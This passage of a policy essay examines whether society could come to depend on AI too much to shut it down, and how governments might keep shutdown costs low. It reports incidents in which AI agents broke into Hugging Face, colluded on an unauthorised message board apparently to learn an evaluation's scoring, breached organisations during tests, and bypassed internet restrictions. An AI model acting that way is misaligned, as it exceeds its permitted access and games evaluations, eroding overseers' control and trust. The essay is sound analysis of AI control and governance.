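But Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also accepts that a government could crush a revolt and end up stronger, or that society could drift along the gradual path for years before unrest began. He makes a good case that the decline would be rougher and less predictable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but he gives much less reason to think the resistance would succeed.

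AI would also gain defenders. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of developers' employees, suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on AI. A hospital administrator who had spent ten years reorganising wards around an AI system might well join this bloc, even if no AI company had ever paid them.

### Powers that governments could lose while they wait

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He assumes they would do this by limiting the computing power anyone may use to train a model. To enforce the limit, they would have to gather AI chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor.

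He groups the dangers into four kinds and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| What goes wrong | Examples | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of chips | Smugglers hide chips, factories spread to more countries, developers defeat the monitoring | Difficult for hidden chips and new factories, but governments could repair the monitoring |
| Limits on training stop working | Developers train one model across many small sites or find methods that need less computing power | Difficult to almost impossible |
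| Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model | A developer trains it or releases it, or it spreads without human help | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically difficult | Society depends on AI, companies gain influence, rival states refuse inspections or go to war | Difficult for dependence and geopolitical change, easier for the rest |

The too-big-to-fail claim centres on the danger of dependence, but Barnett considers other dangers more permanent. Everything he rates as almost impossible to reverse is technical. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The files for a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted.

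More efficient training methods could make the limits useless even if everyone obeyed them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 120 after four years at the slower rate, or three after two years at the faster rate. Inspectors could not find every group of three chips.

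This weakens the argument that slow growth gives governments time. A government could spend four uneventful years watching AI spread gradually through the economy, keep every hospital able to manage without it, and still lose the power to stop someone from building a dangerous model. Barnett doubts that anyone could identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to start tracking chips and monitoring developers' progress now, even if they never need to impose a halt. Otherwise they may wait for clear evidence and act too late, as the government did in the earlier year-by-year example.

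Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They think the limits would be impossible to enforce and would leave many users relying on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. Some of Barnett's proposals would create this kind of dependence. He would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would give inspectors fewer places to visit but make those companies harder to do without.

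Barnett mostly expects dependence on AI to make restraining it less popular, although he accepts that job losses or misuse could turn people against it. Jedlička expects dependence to divide people into supporters and opponents, and thinks either side could win. He also thinks political events can decide which technology a country becomes locked into. In 1846, Parliament settled a long fight between British railway companies over gauge, the distance between the rails. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others, though railways had already built thousands of miles of track.

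Jedlička is persuasive about dependence within a single country, since a determined government can force people to change even a deeply embedded technology. But he also predicts that countries will keep regulating AI very differently, which supports Barnett's pessimism. If protesters persuaded European governments to shut down AI data centres, developers in China and the United States could continue their work. Protests also couldn't get a dangerous model back after thousands of people had downloaded it. Public resistance might reverse dependence even after many years, but it has to come early to prevent the technical losses.

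The two kinds of loss also call for different measures. Barnett's plan would stop developers from training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones unless they were catastrophically dangerous. A hospital could keep its scheduling system, so dependence on current AI would be a weaker reason to oppose the plan than to oppose a shutdown.

### Capability is growing faster than adoption

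The too-big-to-fail claim holds only if dependence on a system develops before the system becomes dangerous enough for governments to want to stop it. Recent figures suggest that the danger could easily come first.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later found that its method had overstated the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that a stricter version of the measure was doubling about every four months.

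Companies are adopting AI much more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). A measure that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on their profits was still 37 per cent.

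The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of dependence on it, because many of them may use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. People have probably started to use AI more intensively since then.

The comparison between capability and adoption is rough. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and a model that completes a long task half the time is not necessarily dangerous. The adoption figures do not distinguish firms that use AI to write advertisements from firms that could not operate without it. Some organizations can also become dependent on AI quickly. The Pentagon came to rely on Claude for intelligence and targeting within about two years, while most American firms were not using AI.

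If the gap persists, a dangerous system could appear while most of the economy could still manage without it. Stopping it would disrupt its users fairly little, so governments would have less reason to hold back. This makes the too-big-to-fail path less likely, but the danger would arrive sooner. It might begin inside the company developing the system. Barnett warns that companies are racing to automate AI research, which could produce far more capable systems without any outside customers. Such a system would be closer to the research prototype that Yudkowsky fears than to a superintelligence that slowly becomes indispensable.

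Barnett observes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so investors may become dependent on AI before users do. Adoption could also catch up with capability quickly, because firms might hesitate for years and then adopt AI in a rush once it fits into their existing procedures. Regulators would then have far less time than early adoption figures suggested.

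### The warning from Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested whether governments respond to a visible warning. OpenAI was evaluating its AI agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

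Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The attack was a very good warning because nobody died, investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened, and the agents had done something researchers had been predicting for years. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that failures will be visible before AI becomes catastrophic. But the developer took a week to connect the attack to its own agents, even though they had left tens of thousands of messages. A more capable system that was trying to hide might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

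The political response was mostly investigations and promises. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. The White House accord and the developers' own pauses were voluntary. New York legislators had passed the state's AI safety law before the break-in, so it was not a response. Congress had not passed a law to control frontier models by 30 November, when the heads of several developers asked the government for binding limits.

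This only modestly supports the premise that governments do not act in time, because legislatures seldom pass major laws within five months. After Continental Illinois nearly collapsed in 1984, Congress took seven years to restrict bank rescues. The break-in also harmed mainly one company, and many voters may never have heard of it. A more serious incident could produce a much faster response.

Little evidence suggests that Congress held back because people depended too heavily on OpenAI's agents. Partisan deadlock, industry lobbying and fear of falling behind China explain the delay at least as well. But the too-big-to-fail claim does not require dependence to have caused the early delay. If governments hesitate for ordinary political reasons while a system is easy to restrict, people can come to depend on it in the meantime, which gives governments a stronger reason to hesitate later.

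The government also had the power to move quickly. It had suspended Anthropic's newest models a month before the break-in. If the length of the tasks that AI could complete kept doubling every four months, it more than doubled between the break-in and the developers' appeal in November.

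## Whether the cost of intervention can be kept low

Governments that are not ready to restrict an AI system can still prepare for doing so, which would reduce the damage from restricting it later. The second premise of the too-big-to-fail claim, that the cost of intervention rises with adoption, would then be false, or the cost would rise slowly enough for officials to keep up. Financial regulators already use several of the methods, but mostly to keep services running rather than to make it possible to do without them.

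*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a health ministry that can switch off an AI system but can't treat patients afterwards has lost control of patient care. Chin and colleagues think people can lose control in this way to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. One of their conditions for staying in control is "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. For the ministry, that means trained staff, other suppliers, and a plan for the first day without the system.

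### Official lists of critical suppliers

The EU and the UK both supervise certain technology companies because banks depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors assess a supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if it thinks disruption to the company's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

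At the start of December 2026, neither the EU's list nor the UK's included a specialist AI developer. The EU had named 19 firms, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The UK named companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

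Officials expect AI developers to come under financial supervision. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank said on 2 December that everyone was expecting an AI firm on the EU list "sooner rather than later", but nobody gave a date (Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*). The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that, as financial companies use AI more, the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*).

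British regulators can give a designated supplier written orders to do, or stop doing, anything they specify, according to *PS16/24* (2024), a policy statement the Bank of England issued with two other regulators. But they oversee only the services that are systemically important to finance, so a hospital that relied on the same supplier would get little protection.

DORA already affects AI developers indirectly, because it requires banks to include certain rights in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as the right to terminate, to move their data elsewhere and to inspect the supplier (Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*). But banks may not know enough to use these rights well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they will use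 the models but may not know the weaknesses. The paper concludes that regulation has to reach the suppliers too.

A public list of indispensable suppliers could also create moral hazard. Customers might treat designation as a mark of quality, or as a sign that the state will keep the supplier in business. Nine respondents to the British consultation doubted that the rules would fully prevent effects on competition, partly because customers would favour designated suppliers, which regulators call the "halo effect". Regulators forbid suppliers to advertise designation as an endorsement, and the Treasury has written that designation implies no judgement on "quality, security or reliability" (HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*).

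Suppliers may see an advantage in designation anyway. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime. They may simply hope supervision will make it easier to sell to banks. Neither regime promises a designated company public money, so designation is only partly comparable to a bank guarantee.

The wording of the British test is more of a problem for a government that may want to suspend a model. The Treasury can designate a developer only by taking the position that disrupting the developer's services could threaten the financial system. The developer's lawyers could quote that position in court to oppose a suspension. Designation would therefore be safer if it came with duties that steadily reduced the damage a suspension would do.

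### Duties that grow with dependence

The largest banks must hold more capital as their systemic importance grows, and AI suppliers could face duties that increase in a similar way. The EU's AI Act already has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that presumptively includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a rough measure of capability and only a weak guide to how hard a model would be to remove. A better measure of that would be how many critical users have no tested alternative and how long they would need to find one.

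The earlier example of the hospitals shows how such a duty could work. A manual backup costs each hospital 3 a year, and managers scrap it once they think a shutdown is unlikely. If the regulator charged the supplier 4 a year for every hospital without a working backup, the supplier would save money by paying each hospital 3 a year to keep one. The thousandth hospital would then have as much reason to keep its backup as the first, and one hospital scrapping its backup would no longer encourage others to do the same.

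The charge works only if it stays above the price of a backup, and that price could rise as experienced staff retire. Inspectors would also have to check that the backups worked, since a hospital and its supplier could share the money and keep a backup only on paper. If the supplier passed the cost on, some hospitals would delay adopting a useful system, and their patients would be worse off.

There is also an economic argument for placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, so competition will not constrain the leading developers enough. They wanted regulators to set standards for safety, reliability and interoperability. Interoperability lets products from different companies work together, which would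 make switching easier. Duties that start only above a certain level of dependence would also spare small developers, which would weaken the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents.

### Running the service without its owner

Officials may hesitate to suspend a model because its developer could go bankrupt. A resolution plan like those that large banks write would let the company fail while its useful services kept running. The plan would have to secure the model's files, enough computing capacity, the engineers who know how to run the system, and money. In an invented example, the service costs $1 billion a month to run, customers keep paying $700 million a month, and they need 18 months to switch to other providers. The administrator running the failed company would need $5.4 billion to cover the gap. The developer could set this money aside in advance, much as a bank holds capital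 against losses.

The British rules for critical third parties contain part of such a plan. A supplier must help customers leave in an orderly way and must not put up undue barriers. The Bank of England expects it to prepare for this before any insolvency. But the supplier has to share its intellectual property only as far as an orderly transition requires, and an insolvency administrator can ask for an exemption.

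A resolution plan is useful when the owner is the problem. If the model itself is dangerous, the plan needs a second version in which the administrator runs the company on an older or more limited model. Officials might also be too afraid to use the plan, as the Swiss authorities were when they rescued Credit Suisse instead of following the plan they had for it. They would probably have more time to act with an AI company than with a bank.

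### Several suppliers

Customers who can switch quickly need neither a rescue nor a long transition. Form3, a payments company on the British list, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one provider is disrupted (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). A bank could similarly send some of its AI work to a second developer's model every day. If it signed a second contract but didn't use it, it might discover in an emergency that its procedures worked only with the first model. The Pentagon could replace Claude largely because other developers already had defence contracts.

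If a government closes one supplier, the others need enough computing capacity to take over its work. If *N* suppliers have equal market shares, each remaining supplier must handle 1/(*N* − 1) more work. This is 25 per cent more with five suppliers and 100 per cent more with two. Closing two out of five would leave each of the others with about 67 per cent more. Few companies would pay to keep that much equipment idle, although developers could free some capacity by postponing the training of new models.

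Having several suppliers helps much less if their models share a fault. Suppose each of four models has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a dangerous tendency. If the chances are independent, the chance that all four have it is 1 in 10,000. If the tendency comes from a training method that all four developers use, that chance could be close to 10 per cent. There are signs that different developers' models share faults. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The misconfiguration may partly explain those breaches, but a regulator could not assume that moving customers from one developer to the other would remove the risk.

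Users of a superintelligence might have no equally capable system to switch to. The closest substitute could be an older model with a longer track record, which regulators could require the developer to keep ready. Slow growth would keep the older model's abilities closer to the newer one's, but today's growth may already be too fast. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a year-old model can handle tasks only an eighth as long. Users who had rebuilt their work around the longer tasks could not simply go back. For some functions, the only way to keep the cost of intervention low may be to withhold them from AI until people have a way to take them back.

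### Rehearsed shutdowns

Developers can restrict a model without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists four ways to do so: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, and banning particular uses. It includes shutdown as a fifth option, and recommends that developers decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who could order it, arrange fallbacks for customers, and write the possibility of restrictions into contracts.

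They illustrate this with an imaginary company that raises the hourly limit on its model's use. Customers can now build AI agents that work without interruption, and some use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for almost everyone but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It helps other safety-critical customers move to fallback systems. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying those responsible for the campaign.

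Exempting emergency services from a restriction limits the disruption it causes, and this makes sense when the threat is misuse by outsiders. If the model itself is misaligned, the exemption could be a serious mistake, because the exempt copies would be running where they could do the most damage. Emergency services therefore need a fallback more than any other customers. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer may hesitate to restrict its own model for fear of losing money, damaging its reputation or falling behind competitors, and that most of their measures can't be enforced on models that people can download.

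British rules already require designated suppliers to test at least once a year whether they could keep their services going through a severe but plausible disruption, and to practise their response to an incident with a sample of the firms they serve. These exercises prepare for accidents in which everyone wants the service back as soon as possible. A rehearsal for a shutdown ordered by the government would test how long customers could manage without the service, so officials could measure the harm instead of relying on the supplier's own warning.

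Financial firms seem to cope well with short disruptions. They reported 3,383 major technology incidents in the EU in 2025, and about 29 per cent of these began with failures at outside suppliers. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. But a bank can get through a 24-hour outage by postponing work, which it cannot do for six months.

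To last that long, it needs people who can still do the work. The simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that regular interruptions would preserve some of their skill. Permanently losing an AI of capability 0.9 would lower performance by about 0.55 if the AI had been unavailable a quarter of the time, and by 0.77 if it had never failed. But working without it a quarter of the time would reduce average performance from 0.9 to 0.76 at best. Most organisations would find that too great a loss for a precaution against something that may never happen. They would lose less by having a small group of staff in each critical service always work without the AI and train others if necessary, though the training would take time. Without some practice of this kind, rules that make suppliers more reliable could leave users less prepared for a shutdown.

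### Stopping training instead of service

A government can often avoid most of the disruption by halting the training of new models and leaving existing ones in service, because nobody yet depends on a model that doesn't exist. Suppose the current system performs at 0.85, its successor would reach 0.90, and the staff could manage 0.40 on their own. Halting the successor deprives users of a 0.05 improvement, whereas withdrawing the current system lowers performance by 0.45, nine times as much. Barnett's plan in *The Closing Window* relies on this difference.

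OpenAI and Anthropic both tried limited versions of this in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models that OpenAI was preparing for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

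Both companies launched products despite these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its pause, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so the wording could cover customers who were using one to browse the web or run code, but the Associated Press reported only a pause in training. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release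 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers were not yet using.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training for at least a few weeks without cutting off its users. They are weaker evidence that a government could impose a long halt, because the companies chose the timing and scope themselves, and a longer halt could hurt investors and worry officials who fear a rival state.

A halt in training also leaves existing models in place, and these can become more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues describe how users can extend a finished model's abilities by connecting it to new tools or finding better ways to instruct it. Meanwhile, more people come to depend on the model. In the earlier year-by-year example, suppose developers stop training in year 3 and the believed probability of disaster stays at 4 per cent. The expected harm remains 40, but if adoption continues as before, the cost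 of a shutdown rises from 16 to 64 by year 5. In this example, the halt keeps the system from getting more dangerous, but officials still lose the option of switching it off at a reasonable cost, so they would also need to use the time to build up fallbacks.

### Rules that may not last

A hospital will keep paying for fallbacks only if it expects the rules requiring them to last. American policy in 2026 gave hospitals little reason to expect that. In June, the executive branch issued orders restricting new models, then lifted them within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary regulation.

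Ramzanali and Lenhart's idea of "regulatory debt" comes from software engineering, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline can make each later feature harder to build. A government builds up this debt when it handles a new technology with laws written for something else, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models. The order worked quickly, but it did not require anyone to maintain a substitute, test a fallback or prepare for the next suspension.

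They propose a new expert agency with powers from Congress to require safety testing and encourage competition. They doubt that the industry could regulate itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under the supervision of a government agency, and AI has no comparable laws or agency.

Lasting rules take time, however. Parliament created the British regime for critical third parties in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations followed in July 2026. If the cost of a shutdown doubled every year, it would rise eightfold in three years. Temporary executive orders may be necessary while a legislature writes lasting rules. These orders could be more useful if they required developers to keep an older model available and critical users to test a fallback before the order expired.
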